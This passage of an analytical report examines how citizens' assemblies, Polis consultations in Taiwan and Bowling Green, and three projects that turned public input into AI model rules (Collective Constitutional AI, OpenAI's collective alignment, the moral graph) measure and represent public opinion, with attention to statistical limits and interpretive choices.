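| Referendum | +1.49 | +1.17 |

People more readily accept a decision they dislike if a citizens' assembly supported it, but a referendum raises acceptance more. When parliament made the decision, average acceptance among people on the losing side was 5.5 without an assembly and 6.3 when an assembly had recommended the decision. It was 6.8 with a referendum alone and 7.1 with both a referendum and an assembly.

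Only people who distrusted politicians responded to the assembly. Among people who trusted politicians highly, neither holding an assembly nor following its advice made a difference. Germann and colleagues find this encouraging, since distrustful people are the ones governments struggle to reach. They had also expected bigger effects among people who thought basic income was important or held strong views on it, but did not find them.

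The assembly did not change people's views on basic income, as participants in all six groups were equally likely to switch sides. Some earlier research had suggested that the public might use an assembly's recommendation as a shortcut to forming an opinion, but there was no sign of that here. Of those who read about an assembly, 34% could not correctly say what it had advised, even though they had just read the text and it was only a few paragraphs long. The main results held among the roughly 40% who remembered everything.

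The participants were also more favourable to basic income than the country as a whole, with 71% supporting it compared with 55% in an earlier representative survey of people in Ireland. This matters less for measuring the effects than it would for estimating support. The researchers chose Ireland because a majority of its voters had heard of citizens' assemblies, so the effects could be weaker where the idea is unfamiliar. But a similar experiment on transport policy in Belgium found the same pattern, with most of the benefit disappearing when politicians ignored the advice.

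A study in Luxembourg used a real assembly of 60 people, which the government had convened in 2022 to advise on climate policy. While the assembly was still meeting, researchers surveyed 2,250 residents and gave most of them one true fact about its members. Some residents learned of a way the members differed from the population, such as that 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population, or that 43% found politics very interesting, compared with 24%. Another group learned that the share of Luxembourg nationals was the same in the assembly as in the country. A control group learned nothing about the members.

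Overall, none of the facts significantly affected how willing people were to accept the assembly's recommendations. Willingness averaged 6.2 out of 10 in the control group and 6.3 in the group given the reassuring fact. The recommendations didn't exist yet, so people were stating a general attitude to such assemblies and could not object to any particular recommendation.

Some smaller groups did react. Among people who had been sceptical or neutral about the assembly in an earlier survey, the reassuring fact raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4. People who had been enthusiastic became less so when they learned that the assembly had too few members with little education, too many government supporters or too many people with pro-climate views. The largest drop, almost one point, was among highly educated people who read that the less educated were under-represented. The less educated did not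 react significantly. These results come from many comparisons in small groups, with p-values mostly between 0.02 and 0.04, so some may be due to chance.

The largest of the experiments, reported in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy* (Suiter, Saude and McNally, 2025), found the least effect. It surveyed 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in 2023. Participants rated their agreement with two statements, one that climate policies are harmful and another that they are ineffective and technology will solve the problem. Most participants then read about an invented climate assembly, which had concluded that profit motives lay behind many of the arguments for delay. The descriptions emphasised either that the members reflected society, that they had also heard from scientists, or that anyone could watch online and send in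 suggestions. Everyone then rated the statements again.

None of the descriptions changed views on whether climate policies are harmful. On the second statement, only the description that mentioned public suggestions had an effect. It was small, about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-10 scale, and was no longer statistically significant once Suiter and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons. People who doubted climate science changed their views slightly more than others when they read that the assembly reflected society, but only on the second statement. Roughly as many participants hardened their views as softened them.

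A real assembly with months of news coverage could have a larger effect than a single page of text about an imaginary one, but many people miss the coverage. Suiter and colleagues cite a survey in which over 40% of Germans had never heard of citizens' assemblies. In Luxembourg, about 70% of the people surveyed had heard of their country's climate assembly, yet on average they answered only one of three factual questions about it correctly. An AI company that announced a rule with the words "a citizens' assembly recommended this" could expect to make some distrustful users slightly more tolerant of the rule, but not to change many minds about it.

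### Does strong agreement inside an assembly predict a majority outside?

The table has nine public votes on proposals that an assembly had clearly endorsed, and the public gave a majority to six of them. This count leaves out the vote on presidential candidates, on which the assembly was evenly split, and the two amendments that the Irish government reworded. The nine votes are not independent, since two concern the same proposal in British Columbia, two concern the same merger, and governments chose most of the questions. Even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%. Nobody has a matching set of similar proposals without an assembly behind them, so it isn't clear that six out of nine is better than usual.

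Stronger agreement in an assembly does not seem to make a public majority more likely. Of the seven votes with a clear assembly percentage, the three with more than 90% support in the assembly produced one public majority and the two lowest public results, apart from the presidential age. Every vote with between 61% and 86% support in the assembly produced a public majority. The subjects are probably the reason. Assemblies were nearly unanimous on electoral systems, which most people hadn't thought about, and more divided on moral questions that the whole country had been arguing over for years.

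Near-unanimity in an assembly is therefore weak evidence that most of the public agrees. It is weakest on technical subjects where the members have learned a great deal that the public has not, and these include many questions about how an AI model should behave.

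## Polis consultations in Taiwan and Kentucky

Members of a citizens' assembly study their subject for weeks or months. On Polis, anyone with the link can usually vote. Gelauff found that the median participant's first visit lasts about four minutes and only 8.5% of participants return. Polis results could still hold for the wider public, because the scoring ranks statements higher when people on opposite sides both accept them. Officials in Taiwan and Kentucky have used such statements to shape policy, and there are enough records of both consultations to show where the statements came from and whom they represent.

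### From votes to a consensus score

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who develop the software, set out the calculation in *Polis*. The calculation starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are usually empty, because few people vote on everything. The software drops participants with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement.

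If people vote on 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Plotting everyone along those two directions gives a flat map on which people who voted alike mostly lie close together. In Taiwan's consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber, the first direction captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out about 72% of the variation.

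The software then uses k-means clustering to look for groups on the map. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that best separates the participants. Grossi points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their own group, so the group's agreement rate may describe them badly.

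Finally, the software calculates each statement's group-informed consensus score, the product of the groups' agreement rates. A statement with 85% support in each of two groups scores about 0.72, and one with 98% in one group and 40% in the other scores about 0.39. With groups of equal size, overall support would be 85% for the first statement and 69% for the second, so multiplying the rates widens the gap. To avoid extreme estimates from a handful of votes, the software adds one to the number of agree votes and two to the total before dividing. If only three members of a group have seen a statement and all agree, the group's rate is 4/5, or 80%. Passes count in the total, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagree vote does.

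### Why the same public could produce a different list

Participants see only some of the statements. Gelauff found that where new statements kept arriving, the median participant voted on 15% of those available, compared with 93% where the list was short and mostly fixed. The software fills in missing votes with averages of other people's votes, which makes people who vote less look more typical than they are. It partly corrects this by moving them away from the centre of the map. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements is placed twice as far out (√(100/25) = 2). Small and colleagues call the correction somewhat ad hoc.

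Nor does everyone have the same chance of seeing every statement. Polis draws the next one by a weighted lottery, in which a statement's weight is

[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−n/5))]²

Here a is the estimated share of voters who agree, p is the share who pass, n is the number of votes so far, and E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last term favours new statements. If two statements have the same E and ten votes each, one that everybody supported has 121 times the weight of one that everybody rejected. A statement whose first few voters happen to disagree with it is therefore shown less often, which leaves fewer later votes to offset the early ones. According to Gelauff, every statement had an equal weight until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. The Bowling Green consultation ran from 14 February to 17 March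 2025, so the lottery may have changed while people were voting.

Listing the most popular statements can also leave out a large minority. If 51% of participants like one set of statements and 49% like another, the list may contain nothing for the 49%. Halpern and colleagues tested this on 13 Polis datasets, after predicting the missing votes and removing statements with more than 60% approval. Choosing by popularity met their benchmark for fair representation in 62% of trials, even with a complete table of votes. Their own method, which uses earlier votes to choose what each newcomer sees, met it in 83% of trials with only 20 votes per person. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) proposes a different aim, a list that gives as many people as possible at least one statement they support.

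Polis's consensus score avoids the 51% problem, but it depends on how many groups the software finds. If participants fall into three camps of equal size, the software might keep all three separate or merge two of them.

| Statement | Agreement in the three camps | Score with three groups | Score with the last two merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 30% | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| B | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.34 | 0.49 |

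With the same votes, B wins if there are three groups and A wins if there are two, because merging two groups hides the one that mostly opposes A. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 consultations and got Polis's number in only 70 of them. In 33 of the other 42, the new calculation found more groups. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better. Scores from consultations with different numbers of groups are also not comparable, since a statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

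The score also affects what people write. Participants can see which statements win support across the map, and MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes them drafting new ones to appeal to both sides. This can uncover real common ground, but the easiest way to avoid opposition is to be vague. In Gelauff's data, 84% of participants' statements had majority agreement, compared with 70% of those that conveners wrote in advance. The weighted lottery may explain some of this difference, because it shows popular statements more often.

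A Taiwanese consultation on caning shows how the search for agreement can shift discussion to a different question. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. At first they split into supporters, opponents and a third group who thought caning too light a punishment. The statements that eventually won broad support were about preventing these crimes, for example with alcohol locks in cars. MIT Technology Review takes this as a sign that people realised they had been asking the wrong question. Even if so, a government that still had to decide about caning would not have found an answer in those statements.

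### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

In 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. Afterwards the government invited activists to build a better way to consult the public, and a group of civic-minded programmers called g0v created vTaiwan, which combines online consultation with face-to-face meetings. One of its early cases was Uber. Audrey Tang, a programmer in the movement who later became digital minister, said vTaiwan's existing process did not work for Uber because the legitimacy of the process had depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing.

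The organisers opened a month of voting on Polis in July 2015. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other stakeholders directly, and used social media to reach the public, including Facebook advertisements meant to attract men and women from different parts of the country. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 participants, while g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* gives more than 4,000. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, an independent reanalysis, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. That is about 27 votes each, well above the average of 10.57 that Halpern and colleagues report. By either figure, participants voted on fewer than 15% of the statements on average. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained.

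The software found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two by the third. One group broadly supported Uber and the other, about twice as large, opposed it. Moats and Tseng think the consultation encouraged this split by asking a yes-or-no question about whether Uber's service had to follow the same laws as taxi companies. They remapped the votes using only agree votes and found many statements that both groups supported, but they acknowledge that much of the conflict may have been in the disagree votes.

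Seven statements won almost universal approval, including calls for fair regulation, for the registration of private passenger vehicles and for drivers to be free to work with several companies. MIT Technology Review attributes such agreement to participants refining their statements to win over the other side. But the list that Moats and Tseng reproduce shows that a moderator had entered some of the ideas on 30 June, two weeks before voting officially opened. These included statements that Uber drivers should have insurance and that taxi and Uber drivers should be able to work for different companies. Participants did agree with these ideas, but they did not have to come up with them.

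The moderator also deleted or reworded statements that were long or unclear. Four of the deleted statements accused the government of failing to enforce its own orders against Uber. A shorter version stayed in. It said that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens did not need to give their opinions, and it received more disagree votes than any other statement. Anyone who agreed with it had little reason to join the consultation, so support for it may have been higher in Taiwan as a whole than among participants.

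Tang took the results into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government then adopted new rules along similar lines. The conflict continued, and in November 2016 Uber urged the president to let the people decide whether it could stay (Toh, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*, 2016). Uber suspended its service on 10 February 2017 (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Uber's Taiwan Trauma*, 2017). In *Press a button and get the facts* (2017), Uber called it absurd to ask it to register as a taxi company. The consultation had started with a similar question. Agreement on insurance and fair regulation had made rules easier to write but had not settled what kind of company Uber was.

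Neither Small and colleagues nor Moats and Tseng report a comparison with a random-sample survey. Small and colleagues say that the facilitators stopped recruiting once turnout matched or exceeded that of ordinary opinion polls. But, as Meng's identity shows, extra volunteers do little to correct for self-selection. The organisers had been more careful when inviting participants. In a note in *UberX 自用車載客*, the original Chinese prompt, they explained that the system was for finding different groups and the opinions they shared, not for counting people.

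### Later consultations in Taiwan

By August 2018 the organisers had used vTaiwan for 26 issues and said that 80% had led to decisive government action. The government did not have to follow the results. In 2016 about 450 people helped work out rules for selling alcohol online, and the government put their suggestions into a draft bill within weeks. A new administration took office that year and withdrew all pending bills, including this one. It then used vTaiwan only for issues in the digital economy, where the people most interested were also likely to be comfortable with an online tool. On pensions or labour law, participants could have differed much more from the public.

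In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to randomly chosen phone numbers to recruit people for a consultation on AI and the integrity of online information. Participants discussed the subject in small online groups. Most recipients never joined, so participants were still self-selected, but being invited no longer depended on following the organisers or seeing an advertisement.

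### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Bowling Green is the main city in Warren County, which had about 150,000 people at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050. The county wanted residents' ideas for a long-term plan. Local organisers worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, to run a consultation called What Could BG Be? in early 2025. The official results, *We Asked. You answered*, report 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 per participant.

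PBS and others describe the turnout as about 10% of Bowling Green's residents. But the question concerned the whole county, and 7,890 participants is only about 5% of its population. According to Apolitical, a website for public servants, the invitation was open to anyone who lived, worked or spent time there, so some participants may have lived elsewhere. Polis also identifies people by a browser cookie, so someone who voted on both a phone and a laptop could be counted twice.

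The organisers stored no demographic data. During the consultation, one of them told the local newspaper that this made it hard to tell who was taking part (Horowitz 2025, *BG 2050*). Collecting no personal data may have encouraged people to join, but it means nobody can weight the results or check whether renters, immigrants or older people were missing.

The organisers published 3,940 ideas, although participants had submitted about 5,500 with a week to go. Each published idea received 263 votes on average, and the average participant voted on about 3% of the published ideas. If the voters had been a random sample, an evenly split idea with 263 votes would have had a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

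Jigsaw's Sensemaker, a tool that runs on Google's Gemini models, sorted the ideas by topic and summarised them. Doug Gorman, the county's top elected official, told the Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront had received over 80% positive feedback. Planners later found strong support for sidewalks, farmland protection and more varied housing. As in Taiwan, people agreed less on methods than on aims, with more mixed opinions on ways of making housing affordable, such as rent regulation and taxes.

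About 100 local volunteers in eight groups combined the public's ideas with their own. The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026 with nine priorities, including riverfront development, a universal childcare and early education system, and a larger convention centre. Because the groups added their own analysis, a priority in the plan did not necessarily score highly on Polis.

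Nobody seems to have published a comparison with a random-sample survey of residents. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. That figure measures confidence in the exercise, not support for any of the ideas.

Gorman compared the consultation with an ordinary town hall meeting, where 23 people might turn up and 20 of them would be unhappy. The consultation was a clear improvement by that standard, since it reached far more people, probably including many who would never attend a meeting. But a county that wants to know what most residents think could also run a survey.

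### Polis with a representative sample

Polis can use a selected sample instead of volunteers, as when Anthropic ran a modified version with a sample matched to American adults on four traits. In Austria in 2022, organisers ran five Polis consultations with more than 5,000 people in total alongside a national citizens' assembly on climate, so that the assembly could use the wider public's opinions. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample compared summaries of opinion. Participants felt better represented by the summary from a social-choice method, which selects statements by formal voting rules, than by the one from Polis.

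No published public consultation from 2026 seems to have paired Polis with a representative sample. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, started a national project inspired by Bowling Green. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project* describes the project's aims, but not how it would choose participants.

### Residents who stayed away

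Multiplying agreement rates across groups protects a minority only if its members take part. A statement with 85% support in each of two groups scores 0.72. If residents who never heard of the consultation had voted and formed a third group, and only 20% of them had agreed, the score would have been 0.14. The calculation leaves out people who don't vote, so a high score may reflect agreement across the whole town or the absence of people who disagree.

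The votes can't be used to estimate total support without an assumption about the people who didn't take part. If 80% of the 7,890 participants backed an idea, and all of them lived in Warren County, support in the whole population could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. A modest assumption narrows that range considerably. If supporters were twice as likely as opponents to take part, true support would be 67%, and they would have to be four times as likely to eliminate the majority. An idea with 60% support would lose its majority if supporters were only one and a half times as likely to take part. The riverfront result is therefore fairly safe unless supporters organised to vote together, but narrower majorities are not.

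Other uses of the results depend less on who took part. One person can point out that a road floods, and the 3,940 ideas are useful to planners even if the people who wrote them were not typical residents. If supporters and opponents of Uber both accept a statement, their positions are compatible on that point, though the result doesn't show how many people hold either. To learn how popular the best ideas are, organisers could ask 400 randomly chosen residents about them, which would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for each idea. Some would not answer, but the organisers could compare the age and neighbourhood of those who did with the census.

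## Projects that turned public input into rules for AI models

In Bowling Green, about 100 volunteers read the results of the consultation and wrote a plan. When public input becomes a rule for an AI model, it goes into a training program, which can't clarify a vague sentence. Researchers have to interpret the input beforehand, and their choices affect the outcome. Three projects have published enough detail to trace those choices: Anthropic and CIP's Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's collective alignment, and the moral graph of Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman.

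| | Collective Constitutional AI | Collective alignment | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | About 500 Americans |
| What they did | Voted on short statements | Ranked chatbot answers | Described and compared values |
| Result | 75 principles | Changes to the Model Spec | A map of values for three questions |
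| Did participants judge the final result? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the project train a model on it? | Yes | No | No |

None of the three put its final result to a fresh sample.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Collective Constitutional AI recruited its participants through the survey company PureSpectrum, whose tools did not let the researchers match the sample to US adults on race. The researchers also screened for familiarity with generative AI by asking whether people had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that leaves 42% who had not, and if the screen removed close to that share, the sample represents only US adults who had been following AI.

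The modified version of Polis required participants to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 each. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, perhaps because they divided by the 1,127 submitted statements instead of the number of participants. At 38 votes each, collecting 465 votes on each of 275 statements would take about 3,350 people, not 3,800.

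Huang and colleagues wrote 21 example statements to start the process and based seven of them directly on Anthropic's own list of principles. In pilots without examples, participants were often confused and proposed things that were out of scope. The researchers doubt the examples affected the final list, since only the first few voters were more likely to see them. But those voters also wrote statements, and the examples may have influenced what they wrote.

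Moderation reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. The researchers had set their criteria in advance and removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant statements and those too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

They also removed statements that no change to the constitution could bring about. One was "The AI should report illegal activity", which raised a question about what participants wanted from AI but was removed because the chatbot of 2023 had no way to report anything. AI agents that can send email could now follow this rule, which would probably be divisive.

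Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements people submitted, a larger share than the vote removed afterwards. Many of the deleted statements were probably repeats, but the published totals don't break down the deletions by criterion.

The vote then decided which of the 275 statements went into the constitution. Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. Anthropic's own list, which they call the Standard constitution, contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers took statements from the top of the public ranking until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They wanted lists of similar length because their training method was designed for the Standard constitution and might fail on a very different one.

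This was a sensible engineering decision, but it meant that how popular a public rule had to be depended on the length of a company document. If Anthropic's list had contained 60 ideas, the public's constitution would have had a higher cut-off and fewer rules. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off had no true reference point.

The cut-off also fell where many statements had similar scores. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off. Each statement got at most about 139 votes on average, or about 70 from each opinion group if the groups were the same size. For a statement with 85% support in both groups, the score would have a standard error of about 0.05, more than twice the distance between the median and the cut-off. Statements with true scores between about 0.67 and 0.77 could easily have ended up on either side. Statements near the top, where the highest score was 0.96,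 were safely above the cut-off.

### From principles to training

The researchers then merged similar statements by hand. Three people did this independently, then settled their differences by consensus. For example, they combined a statement about thoughtful and truthful answers with one about giving information honestly.

Merging matters because of how Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022, works. In the first stage, the model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle. Developers use many such choices to train a scoring model, and the chatbot then learns by trial and error to write answers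 that score highly.

An idea that appears in several principles comes up more often in the draw and so has more influence. The word "harmless" appears six times in the Standard constitution. Huang and colleagues removed such repetition from the public's list, since several people might have submitted the same idea only because they hadn't seen one another's statements. As a result, the program draws a principle that nearly everyone supported no more often than one that barely passed the vote.

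The method requires principles in the form "Choose the response that…", but participants had voted on sentences about what the AI should do. The researchers reworded these as little as possible. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Even this small change affects the meaning. A person can agree that a chatbot should be respectful without wanting the most respectful answer possible, which might be so deferential that it never corrects a mistake. Prohibitions change too. "The AI should not do X" rules out X, but a judge that must choose between two answers that both do X will pick the milder one, and the program will reward that answer.

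Participants also did not decide what should happen when principles conflict. For example, one principle in the public's constitution favours clear and concise answers, while another favours the answer least likely to give information without high confidence that it is valid. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may get either a short answer or a carefully qualified one, depending on which principle had more effect in training. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, but say that these trade-offs need much more human input.

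### How the public's model differed

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, showing all sides of an issue, and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also mostly described behaviour to encourage, while the Standard constitution more often described behaviour to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data, the number of steps and the random seeds. The two models did about equally well on most tests.

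| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores, which come from chess, turn the results of many one-to-one comparisons into a single scale. Here paid raters in the United States talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, 500 times for each pair of models. The 22-point gap on harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and would mean that raters chose the Standard model about 53% of the time.

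The public's model had its clearest advantage on social bias, where it showed less bias than the Standard model on all nine dimensions, including age, religion, nationality and disability. The test measures how often a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions when the text doesn't give enough information, such as which of two people, one old and one young, struggled with a phone. Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on accessibility may explain the comparatively large drop in bias for disability. But lower bias doesn't by itself show that the model did what participants wanted, since a company could have reduced bias without asking anyone.

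OpinionQA, a test built from American opinion surveys, compares a model's answers with those of political groups from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The model trained on the public's rules and the Standard model both gave answers closer to those of liberals. For every group, the model trained on the public's rules was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the Standard model.

Huang and colleagues believe this is because the public's model declined to answer more often, usually with a reply that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. The public's principles call for impartiality, so a model that follows them should avoid taking sides on political questions. People who took the original surveys picked answers, so a model that declines to answer resembles them less.

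If this is right, the low score is a sign that the rules worked. The participants may have wanted a chatbot that stays out of politics, but OpinionQA gives high scores only to chatbots that share their politics. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, which they could have done by comparing the two models on only the questions both answered. If the gap disappeared, refusals would be the likely cause.

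The public's model stated facts more readily than the Standard model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the evidence shows it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. When asked whether murder should be legal, it said it could not recommend this, while the Standard model avoided the subject. These examples fit the public's emphasis on evidence, but they don't show how often users would notice a difference, because two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences.

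There is therefore some evidence that a constitution shapes a model's behaviour, though Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. With only one model per constitution, it is also hard to tell how much scores would vary between training runs. It would have been especially informative to train a third model on statements from a second sample of Americans. If that model had differed from the first public model as much as the first public model differed from the Standard model, the choice of participants would have mattered as much as the decision to ask the public.

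### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour, so that they can connect a principle with its effects. OpenAI built its 2025 exercise on examples, and participants did not have to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each prompt came with four answers. OpenAI had generated three of them to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, a model of the time. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking, in their native language if they preferred. They also rated criteria for a good answer and wrote their own.

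To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, which contains no rankings, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech, specifically political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

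How good 80% is depends on what it counts. If it is the share of pairs of answers that a person and the ranker put in the same order, two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average. Four answers make six pairs, so 80% would mean agreeing on just under five of the six.

An average of 80% could also result from very different patterns of agreement. Four fifths of people might agree with the ranker on every pair while the other fifth always disagree. No single set of rules could then do better, because any change that pleased the minority would displease a larger group. Alternatively, everyone might agree with the ranker on four fifths of the pairs and disagree with it on the rest, in which case OpenAI could bring agreement to 100% by changing a few rules. Disagreement clustered around a few subjects, which suggests that at least some of it is of this second kind. OpenAI left disagreement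 among the participants for later research.

The ranker had also learned from data on human preferences before it saw the Spec, so it might have agreed with people quite often without the document. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much of the 80% the text contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier training probably affected the rankings, and that a different model could interpret the same sentence differently. It gives the example of the instruction that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could lead to several rankings of the same four answers.

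OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. This can be repeated cheaply with far more people. But if a developer uses the same rankings to suggest changes and to choose among them, the improvement will look larger than it would with new participants, for the same reason that the top statements in a vote look more popular than they are.

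In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported each one. The researcher caught things the automated method missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. Some only clarified ambiguous wording where participants agreed with what the Spec intended, while others would have changed a principle. Staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits, such as whether a model could reliably infer a user's intentions. OpenAI was less willing to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which neither users nor developers can override. It adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle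 or because they weren't feasible.

There is a reasonable case for this filter, because participants judged one conversation at a time. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a single persuasive political message might still object to a system that writes millions of them, each aimed at a different voter. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants assessed without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence. But OpenAI did not take the proposals back to the participants to see whether they would change their minds, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted their answers.

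An alternative would be to show participants each proposed rule, OpenAI's objection to it and a few answers a model would give under it. OpenAI itself says that finding the ground truth would mean asking people directly about a change and its effects on the model. That would take longer, but it seems feasible with 1,000 people who had already done the first task.

OpenAI has separately tested whether models follow the Spec, using prompts that cover all the parts of the document about text-only conversations. The later GPT-5 models in the test had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent. That figure can't be combined with the 80% to estimate how often a model does what people want, because the failures may overlap. A model could break the Spec on political questions in a way participants would have liked, or break it on honesty, where nearly everyone agrees with the document.

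### The moral graph

The first two projects had trouble with meaning. Anthropic's participants agreed on sentences that might mean different things to different people, and OpenAI had to guess at the reasons behind rankings. The moral graph is an attempt to record the reasons themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues begin with six criteria for an alignment target:

- It is fine-grained enough to give a model real guidance.
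- It generalises to situations that nobody asked about.
- It gets wiser as more people take part.
- It is robust, so that a well-resourced outsider can't easily manipulate it.
- It is legitimate, in that the people a model affects endorse the values in it.
- Outsiders can audit it.

A list of principles is easy to inspect because anyone can read it, but it may be too vague for specific cases. "Be respectful", for example, gives a model little guidance on how to answer a religious teenager who is thinking about an abortion.

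In the trial, a language model interviewed each participant about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult question like that one. If the person answered with a slogan or a policy, the model asked for the reasons behind it. The model then wrote a short values card listing what the person thought deserved attention in such a situation, for example whether the girl has someone she trusts to talk to. The participant could correct the card.

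Next, participants saw pairs of values, each with a story about somebody who had moved from one to the other, and said whether that person had become wiser. The values are the points of the graph, and each judgment that one value is wiser than another in a given situation adds weight to an arrow pointing to the wiser one. In that situation, a model should use the values the arrows lead to.

The result can differ from a vote. Suppose 60 people say the chatbot should explain what the girl's religion teaches, and 40 say it should help her find someone she trusts. A vote would choose the first value. But if 25 of the 60 think the second value is wiser once they see it, and only five of the 40 think the reverse, the second wins by 60 judgments to 40, although fewer people proposed it.

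Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of about 500 Americans on three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the outcome was fair. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion, even though nobody had labelled these women as experts. This is promising for the third criterion because it suggests that people recognise useful experience in others.

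The trial is weaker evidence on the other criteria. Its 500 participants had no particular reason to cheat, so it can't show that the graph would resist an organised campaign, and three questions are too few to show that it generalises. The language model could also have influenced the result, both when it wrote the cards and through the stories, since a well-told story can make almost any change of mind look like growth. Repeating the trial with a different interviewer model and a new sample would show how much the result depended on the first model. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so the trial didn't show whether this richer record of values would lead to better answers than a list of principles.

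### Public input in the rules that companies use now

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added one principle from the public's 2023 constitution, on respect for disability rights, to its own list. Anthropic used the rest of the public's list only in the experiment.

Anthropic has since moved away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles, as Nolan (2026) reported in January in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the replacement as a holistic document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Askell and colleagues credit staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and thank outside reviewers, but they credit no public vote or representative sample.

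The new format also makes a vote harder to use. A statement that wins on Polis can go straight into a list of principles, as the one on disability did. But a long document needs reasons, exceptions and priorities too, and the vote doesn't provide them. If the company's staff write those, it is hard to tell how much of the resulting passage came from the public.

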